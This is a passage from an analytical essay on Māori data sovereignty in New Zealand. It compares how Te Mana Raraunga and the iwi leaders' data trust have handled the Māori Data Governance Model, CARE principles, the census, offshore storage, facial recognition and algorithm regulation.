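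The workshops took place in 2020. A later Stats NZ page puts them in "late 2021", which must be a mistake, because the same page lists them as completed in November 2020 and the reports on them as completed in May 2021. Kukutai and colleagues also give 2020, with three online workshops followed by two in person at the end of the year. They report senior representatives from 16 agencies. Stats NZ lists 13 agencies, not including itself, which may explain part of the difference.

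Members of Te Mana Raraunga took part on the Māori side, along with the iwi leaders, the trust, the Māori Women's Welfare League and others. The participants settled on the image of a *waka hourua*, a double-hulled canoe, with Māori in one hull and the government in the other. Māori participants pointed out that the government had invested only in its own hull. They wanted more than voluntary principles, and they did not want another advisory committee.

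A joint working group was then supposed to develop the Model, but its Māori members did the writing. The officials agreed that the Māori members had the expertise, and thought their own time would be better spent studying what might help or hinder the Model inside government. This was sensible, and it meant the writers didn't have to negotiate every sentence with 16 agencies. But the 2020 plan had defined success as a model "created by Iwi Māori and the Crown", and a chief executive who dislikes the finished text can more easily treat it as outside advice because her own staff didn't help write it.

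### The COVID Tracer app

The Ministry of Health released the NZ COVID Tracer app in May 2020. Users scanned QR codes to keep a diary of places they visited, and Bluetooth logged other users' phones nearby. If someone caught the virus, contact tracers could ask for this information. In 2024, researchers including Kukutai published an assessment of the app against the Model.

The Model has no assessment tool, so the researchers built one with 24 criteria across the eight pillars. They read the ministry's privacy assessments, the instructions for contact tracers and a Cabinet briefing, and drew on interviews with contact tracers and people who had worked on the app. Then they held an online workshop and marked each criterion met, partly met or not met. They did not calculate an overall score because so many marks depended on judgement.

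The app met seven criteria, partly met seven and failed nine. The assessors considered the remaining criterion, on consent to open publication of Māori data, not relevant. West reports eight as partly met, presumably including that one.

The app did best on consent and limiting what it collected, because the diary stayed on a person's phone unless she agreed to share it. Once she did, the ministry kept the data on Amazon servers in Sydney, so the app failed on storage. It also failed because the assessors found no sign that Māori had shared in design decisions, and because iwi had no way to get data back. The lack of a Māori-language version helped lower its mark for anti-racist practice to "partly met".

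There are some reasons to be cautious about these marks. The researchers judged the app by a standard written after the ministry built it, and Kukutai was applying a model she had helped to write. Some failures are based on a lack of written evidence, and the documents may not record informal conversations with Māori. However, the Ministry of Health paid for the work, so the researchers had no obvious reason to be harsh.

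The criteria can also conflict. The app passed for collecting only the data it needed, but failed on classification partly because that data did not identify anyone as Māori. Fixing this would have meant collecting more data. Passing a criterion also did not mean that the app worked in practice. It passed on potential benefit to Māori, although contact tracers used it so little that many people who could have been warned never were.

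With CARE alone, the assessors would probably have made most of the same complaints, because CARE covers Māori leadership, skills, language and records of where data came from. To conclude that Sydney was the wrong place for the servers, they would first have had to argue that storage overseas weakened Māori control. With the six principles, they would have identified that problem immediately. Those principles also cover nearly all the other failures in general terms.

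The Model's advantage lay more in making faults hard to explain away than in finding them. A ministry would struggle to argue that iwi could get their data back from a system with no means of returning it, whereas it can always argue that its app served the collective benefit.

### Endorsement and authority

The best argument for general principles like CARE is that communities can use them abroad. If a hapū finds that a Berlin museum holds recordings of its chants, Te Tiriti has no force there, and the curators are unlikely to have read a model written for the New Zealand public service. But they may well have heard of CARE, and if the museum or its funder has endorsed it, the hapū can ask them to honour that commitment. The argument is strongest for small communities that have no lawyers or data policies of their own.

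CARE has spread to international bodies, other Indigenous regions and specialist scientific fields. West lists UNESCO's recommendation on open science and a World Economic Forum framework among the texts that refer to it or build on it. *Open science in Sámi research* describes a network that Sámi researchers set up in June 2021 to adapt CARE to their region. By 2026, crystallographers were also commending it, in *Crystallography in Open Science and its open educational resources*. Te Mana Raraunga reports that the organisers of the 2025 global conference in Canberra reserved the third day for talks with non-Indigenous groups. A shared set of terms presumably helps in such talks, though Te Mana Raraunga's account does not record any commitments from those groups.

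The IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, may have adopted CARE in the most practical way. Kukutai and colleagues list its recommended practice on the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data among the texts that affirm or adopt CARE. Provenance is the record of where data came from. If database designers include a place for it, a researcher who downloads a file years later can see which people to ask.

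West describes digital labels that already do something similar. The iwi Te Whakatōhea uses them in an app of its songs to explain when a song is appropriate. But the labels have no legal force, and the IEEE treats a "recommended practice" as weaker than a full standard. Users can learn from either one whom to ask, but they are not required to ask.

Sceptics think this is typical, and that institutions readily endorse general principles because doing so requires nothing of them. Institutions often soften the wording when they adopt it. CARE calls for Indigenous authority over data to "be empowered", but the University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* page calls only for it to "be respected". The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* page extends CARE to "marginalised communities", which is generous but obscures Indigenous peoples' claim to a right to govern, not only to fair treatment.

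New Zealand institutions have also presented the Māori principles in weaker form. The University of Auckland's *Māori data sovereignty* page only encourages researchers to consider the subject. The New Zealand foreign ministry's *Maori Data Governance Strategy* has six principles, five of which share their names with Te Mana Raraunga's. It defines *rangatiratanga* as "The ability to exercise control and leadership" without specifying whose ability, whereas in Te Mana Raraunga's version the right to control belongs to Māori.

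Kremer, Crengle and colleagues (2025) report in *The Māori Health Data Governance Model* that nobody had yet meaningfully implemented the Māori Data Governance Model in health settings. They turned it into an 11-item checklist for health projects and used CARE to help write the questions, so CARE and the Model work well enough together. One item asks each project to name a chief steward for Māori health data, but a project without one can explain why instead, for example because the people it approached were too busy. In November 2025, West found that uptake of all these frameworks was still voluntary and warned that commitments could remain symbolic.

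Endorsement transfers no authority, as the sceptics say, but this is a weakness of the Model almost as much as of CARE. Local texts get results when law or money backs them. Carroll, Rodriguez-Lonebear and Martinez cite the US National Institutes of Health, which requires the projects it funds to submit their genomic data to a shared database. A tribe can request an exemption if its own laws or policies keep ownership of research data with the tribe. In Canada, the federal government gave the First Nations Information Governance Centre C$73 million towards a national data strategy. In New Zealand, West reports, the Health Research Council has written the six principles into its policies on Māori health research. The council invests about NZ$126 million a year, which gives researchers a financial reason to read the principles.

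The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), which Kukutai co-authored, calls CARE a minimum standard and gives priority to local frameworks where they exist. For New Zealand, it lists both the six principles and the Model, without ranking them. A foreign archive with Māori data should therefore start with the New Zealand texts. CARE is more useful to peoples who have not written their own rules, and for getting the archive to listen in the first place.

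In New Zealand, some of the authority the Model needs could come without a new Act. Under section 57 of the Public Service Act, an official who leads on a subject across government can, with a minister's approval, set standards that chief executives must apply. When the Model was published, there were four such standards, covering dates of birth, names, street addresses, and gender and sex. Standards for iwi affiliation and Māori descent were planned for later, and would be modest but binding gains.

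## Where their public positions agree and where they differ

Te Mana Raraunga and Te Kāhui Raraunga do not appear to have signed a public statement together. Te Mana Raraunga's archive of public statements lists none made with Te Kāhui Raraunga or the iwi leaders. Neither body seems to object to joint statements in general, since Te Mana Raraunga made one submission with the University of Auckland and Te Kāhui Raraunga has issued a press release with Stats NZ.

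Te Kāhui Raraunga and Te Mana Raraunga have often made the same demands separately, and they have appeared at each other's events. The separate demands are better evidence of agreement, because a speaker doesn't have to share the host's views.

### The 2018 census

On 24 July, when Stats NZ was still promising "accurate and high-quality data", Te Mana Raraunga (2018) published a technical statement explaining why it doubted this. Stats NZ had "full or partial" information on about 90 percent of people, but the network pointed out that "partial" seemed to include people who had not filled in a form but appeared on a list of who was in the house. The real response rate therefore had to be below 90 percent, and it would be lower still for Māori, whom the 2013 census had missed at about three times the European rate (6.1 percent against 1.9 percent). The network thought the Māori rate might be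 under 80 percent, and it turned out to be 68.2 percent.

The network was worried about Māori representation in Parliament as well as statistics, because the census helps decide how many Māori electorates there are. Officials divide the South Island's general electoral population by 16 to get a quota, then divide the Māori electoral population by that quota. If the quota were 60,000 and the Māori electoral population were 420,000, there would be seven Māori seats. If the census missed a tenth of that Māori population, the result would be 6.3, which rounds down to six seats. Iwi also had money at stake, because the Crown had used iwi counts from the 2001 census to share out fisheries assets.

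In July 2018, the network demanded an independent review of the census and Māori governance of Māori data across the whole official statistics system. Stats NZ commissioned a review and appointed an outside panel on data quality, but journalists were also asking about the response rate by then, so the network was not solely responsible. The network did not get the system-wide governance it had demanded.

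The following April, Te Mana Raraunga (2019) called the limits of the Māori data "an unacceptable brake" on Māori wellbeing. In July, Te Mana Raraunga (2019) objected to how Stats NZ had filled the gaps. About 23 percent of the Māori in the final dataset were added from other government records or old census forms, compared with 8 percent of Europeans, and Māori had no say in the change of method. When the review came out in August, Te Mana Raraunga (2019) welcomed its findings, which included too few field staff and poor efforts to reach Māori, and called for investment in data systems led by Māori and iwi. The outside panel later judged the electoral counts acceptable, so the fear about seats seems not to have come true.

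The iwi leaders responded to the same failure by negotiating the agreement with Stats NZ that led to Te Whata. The low count had practical effects. For example, a South Auckland health service missed out on major funding, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Why counting Maori became so important to iwi* (2024). Te Whata is more or less what the network had asked for in August 2019, an iwi-led data system with government funding.

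### From a better census to no census

The iwi leaders had a seat on the 2023 census programme board, according to Stats NZ's *2023 Census to help shift outcomes for Māori*. The associate minister, Meka Whaitiri, promised no repeat of 2018, Waatea News' *Iwi scrutiny for Census 2023* (2022) reported after a planning meeting that the leaders' group attended. Iwi ran the collection themselves in parts of Northland, Gisborne and the eastern Bay of Plenty.

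The trust and Stats NZ then released the first results together in May 2024. In a joint statement carried in Kumara Vine's *Census release on Te Whata important milestone for iwi data*, they said no previous census release had included data on a platform the government didn't own. This was an achievement, but Stats NZ still missed its target response rate for Māori.

The day after the release, the leaders' chair, Rāhui Papa, asked on the radio for a bigger part in the next census (RNZ's *Data Iwi Leaders Group wants expanded role in census*, 2024). On 18 June 2025 the statistics minister, Shane Reti, announced that the government would not hold that census, due in 2028, and would stop surveying the whole population (RNZ's *Five-yearly Census to be scrapped from 2030*, 2025). From 2030, Stats NZ will rely on records that agencies already hold, plus smaller surveys.

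Reti's main reason was money. The census cost NZ$104 million in 2013 and $325 million in 2023, and the next one would have cost about $400 million. Officials also made a fairness argument in Stats NZ's *Regulatory Impact Statement Modernising the census*. With the money available, they expected only 55 to 60 percent of Māori to respond to a full survey in 2028, a lower rate than in 2018, and there would have been no iwi-led collection.

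This is a decent argument against a cheap census, but it assumes the budget is fixed. An independent panel of ten experts had recommended one more large survey in 2028 because the government's data systems weren't ready. Officials dropped that option when its estimated cost proved too high. At that stage, their paper gave no dollar figures for the costs of the options it compared, and the officials who reviewed its quality complained about this.

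Mikaere gave the trust's position the next day in RNZ's *The traditional Census has been switched off* (2025). She supported modernising data collection but feared that the change could "roll back the progress we've made". Agencies' records are poor on iwi affiliation, Māori descent and te reo Māori (the Māori language), and they miss people who don't use services. A remote family that rarely sees a doctor or social worker would barely appear in them. Small iwi face a further problem because the new annual survey will cover at most five percent of the population. An iwi of 2,000 people might have about 100 members in it, too few to say much about its children or elderly.

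The network issued its own statement that June. According to 1News' *Scrapping the Census* (2025), the network's view is that data is a living taonga, which Māori must govern under Te Tiriti. Four people affiliated with the network, two of them in its working group, made a fuller argument (Greaves, Tarapa-Dewes and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that they were "not opposed to updating" the census, provided the new approach followed Te Tiriti and the Mana Ōrite agreement. They were writing under their own names, but they used the iwi leaders' agreement as the standard for judging the Crown.

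Some individuals were harsher. Caleb Moses, who co-wrote the trust's Model and has served on the network's working group, told 1News that successive governments had systematically undermined public trust. In a comment to the Science Media Centre, Kukutai doubted that "the powers-that-be have really thought all of this through". She pointed out that the Netherlands, which counts its people from records, has high-quality municipal registers and doesn't collect ethnicity data. She disclosed her ties to both the network and the trust, so her comment is hard to attribute to either.

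### The 2021 meeting on iwi affiliation

On 26 October 2021 the network hosted an online meeting about how to collect data on people's iwi affiliations. Mikaere spoke for the Data Iwi Leaders Group, and Dan Te Kanawa spoke for the Tūhono Trust, which runs a service that helps Māori register their affiliation. A panel and small-group discussions followed.

The notes in Te Mana Raraunga's *Iwi Affiliation Data* (2021) don't attribute points to speakers, so they can't be treated as the position of Mikaere or the iwi leaders, but they do show what people in both circles were arguing about. Participants wanted people and families to come first, then iwi, then the Crown. They distinguished between ticking a box on a government form, where people identify themselves, and joining an iwi's register, where the iwi checks the claim. Checking takes time and money, and is easier for a small iwi.

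Some hoped that iwi would become the "one true source" of iwi data. But many Māori belong to several iwi and have a right to choose which of them gets their details, so others saw a need for a central source under Māori control. A system made up only of iwi registers would leave out the people who didn't know their iwi, about 17 percent of Māori in the 2013 census.

Another hope was that only iwi would be able to see information about a specific iwi. The trust was more open in 2024, when it published census figures on Te Whata for anyone to use. The two positions are compatible if the public sees totals and only the iwi sees records about its members, though a total for a very small iwi can still identify someone.

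### Data held overseas

After the iwi leaders signed their agreement with Internal Affairs in June 2021, the trust commissioned a report, *Māori data sovereignty and offshoring Māori data*, which Kukutai co-wrote. Agencies were moving data to overseas cloud services because they considered these cheaper and more secure. The report's experts disputed that local services were less secure or reliable, according to the NZ Herald.

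The trust wanted Māori to take part in setting policy on cloud services and government purchasing, and it wanted contracts for those services to include requirements on Māori data sovereignty. It also asked the government to invest in local storage, but it did not ask for a ban. The government continued its discussions with the leaders, who were already working with Internal Affairs on how cloud policy should take account of Māori data sovereignty. No minister seems to have promised to move data back to New Zealand. The trust has since opened its own storage network, Te Pā Tūwatawata, which gives iwi an alternative.

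The network has no comparable report, although its 2018 principles say that Māori data should stay in New Zealand whenever possible. In its closest statement, on 14 October, Te Mana Raraunga (2020) objected to a passport system in which an American company, DXC, would process facial images through a subsidiary. The network thought the contract's controls were too weak and demanded a full assessment of the privacy risks. Internal Affairs had done only a shorter preliminary one. The department had found high and medium risks but concluded that it could handle them, according to RNZ's *Facial recognition deal too weak to protect Māori data sovereignty* (2020).

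The two bodies broadly agree on storage, though the trust has done much more of the work on it. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, went further than either in November 2026. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), she said that foreign companies would take Māori data and sell it back to Māori as knowledge about their own ancestry. She wants her marae (communal meeting ground) to host data on its own land. Craig draws on the network's principles but was not speaking for it.

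### Facial recognition and algorithms

The network has criticised facial recognition more than once. In March 2021 RNZ found that young people from seven Māori families had reported police officers photographing them and sending their details to a national database. Police Commissioner Andrew Coster replied in RNZ's *Facial recognition used on photos of unidentified suspects only* (2021) that police used the technology only on photos of unidentified suspects. Five days later, Te Mana Raraunga (2021) called on police to "open its black box".

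Police commissioned an expert review, which in December 2021 advised them to keep their pause on live facial recognition, review how they collected and kept facial images, and uphold Te Tiriti in partnership with Māori. Victoria University of Wellington's *Expert review puts spotlight on police use of facial recognition technology* (2021) lists all ten recommendations. This was a fairly good result for the critics, but it may not last, because a 2026 bill would give police broad powers to collect and keep photos, videos and voice recordings. In Mana Mokopuna's *Submission on the Policing Amendment Bill 2026* (2026), the Children's Commissioner opposes these powers, partly because of the risk to Māori children.

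Internal Affairs moved more slowly. In a June 2023 memo, its managers admitted that they had used biometrics for years with "unanswered questions" about how well the technology worked for different groups (RNZ's *Facial recognition* (2023)). In 2024, four years after the network's statement, the department commissioned an evaluation of bias in its newer online identity check in response to concerns about fairness, according to its *Identity Check Bias Evaluation*.

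The iwi leaders and the trust do not appear to have made public statements on either the passport system or the police photographs. Both bodies have commented extensively on algorithms more generally. In 2019 the government drafted an Algorithm Charter, a set of promises about fair and open use of algorithms that agencies could choose to sign. Te Mana Raraunga rejected the idea of a voluntary charter in its February 2020 submission. The trust published its framework for AI in October 2025 (RNZ, *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025).

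| | Te Mana Raraunga, 2020 | Te Kāhui Raraunga, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Charter | Insufficient; regulate instead | Overhaul it |
| Rules | Regulation with accountability and redress | A government-wide AI policy and data standards |
| Oversight | Independent, with regular reports on effects on Māori | An independent monitoring body |
| Openness | Useful, but does not make a system acceptable | A public register of algorithms |
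| Role for Māori | Governance at all levels | Leadership in AI governance, with investment in expertise |
| When a system does harm | A way to appeal and get redress | The ability to change or leave the system |

These demands are similar, but the attitudes behind them differ. The network complained that the draft assumed algorithms were inevitable and improved people's lives, but offered no evidence for this, least of all for Māori. The trust also warned about bias, but Mikaere presented ethical AI as an opportunity for the country and said that Māori data sovereignty was "really not about restriction". If an official were deciding whether to buy a risk-scoring tool, the network would ask for proof that it was needed, while the trust would ask that it be built properly and with Māori. The five years between the two texts may explain some of this difference, since by 2025 there was less point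 in asking whether government would use AI at all.

The government went ahead with the Charter. Officials told the minister that submitters strongly supported having one (data.govt.nz's *Developing the Charter*). In data.govt.nz's *Consultation and submissions summary*, 68 percent of submitters called it an important step, because nothing else was in place, and some warned that strict rules would hold back innovation. The summary also quotes the network's prediction that a charter was "highly likely to fail" and includes the University of Otago's proposal for a regulator that would keep a register of government algorithms. The trust was therefore asking in 2025 for things the government had already heard six years earlier, and no minister appears to have agreed to them since.

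### Whether negotiation gets more than pressure

People who favour negotiation can point to the 2023 census, when iwi were in charge of collecting forms in Gisborne and the results appeared on Te Whata on release day. Press releases would not have achieved either, because both needed people who could sit on a programme board for months and an organisation that Stats NZ could contract with.

But the Crown can withdraw what it gives in this way. The iwi leaders had helped with a census that the government then abolished. The census's replacement allows for "partnership-based solutions", such as surveys designed with iwi, and Stats NZ has named the trust as a partner. The trust also asked for investment in Māori data skills and a clear plan for the gaps that will appear in the meantime. Officials recorded both requests but didn't commit money to either.

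Outside pressure mostly produced reviews, but the census review recommended partnerships with iwi in August 2019, and the iwi leaders signed their agreement with Stats NZ eleven weeks later. The network's year of public criticism probably made the agency keener to sign. If so, public criticism and negotiation worked better together than either would have alone, though nobody seems to have planned it.

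Neither group's method has won binding power. While Parliament considered a new statistics law in 2021 and 2022, Te Mana Raraunga asked for a Māori Chief Data Steward and for wording that recognised data as a taonga. Te Kāhui Raraunga was still proposing such a steward in its 2023 Model. The 2022 Act requires the Government Statistician to consult Māori about the census, but it left the government free to end the traditional census.

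The trust's offshoring report weakens the common concern that agency funding makes it go easy on agencies. On the census, the concerns Mikaere gave RNZ closely match those officials recorded in a confidential paper, so she was saying much the same in public as in private. The leaders' agreement with Internal Affairs can't explain why they didn't join the network's passport and police statements on facial recognition, because they signed it after both statements came out.

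More seriously, agencies can use the relationship to deflect criticism. In July 2025 Stats NZ told 1News that it had designed the new census approach "in collaboration with iwi and Māori", and mentioned its work with the trust. Two weeks earlier, Mikaere had said only that the trust was involved in some of the consultation, and that she still had many concerns. Internal Affairs similarly said of its online identity check that it had worked closely with iwi leader groups on the business case, then conceded that "we have not consulted with Iwi-Māori" on the privacy assessments (RNZ).

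The trust can correct such claims, but it has to work with the same officials the next week. The network has less to lose by correcting them, which is a good reason for it to stay outside even if the two want the same things. On the census and storage, they want nearly the same things but pursue them differently. Their aims differ a little more on algorithms, because the network's submission left open the possibility that Māori would be better off if the government didn't use some of them at all.
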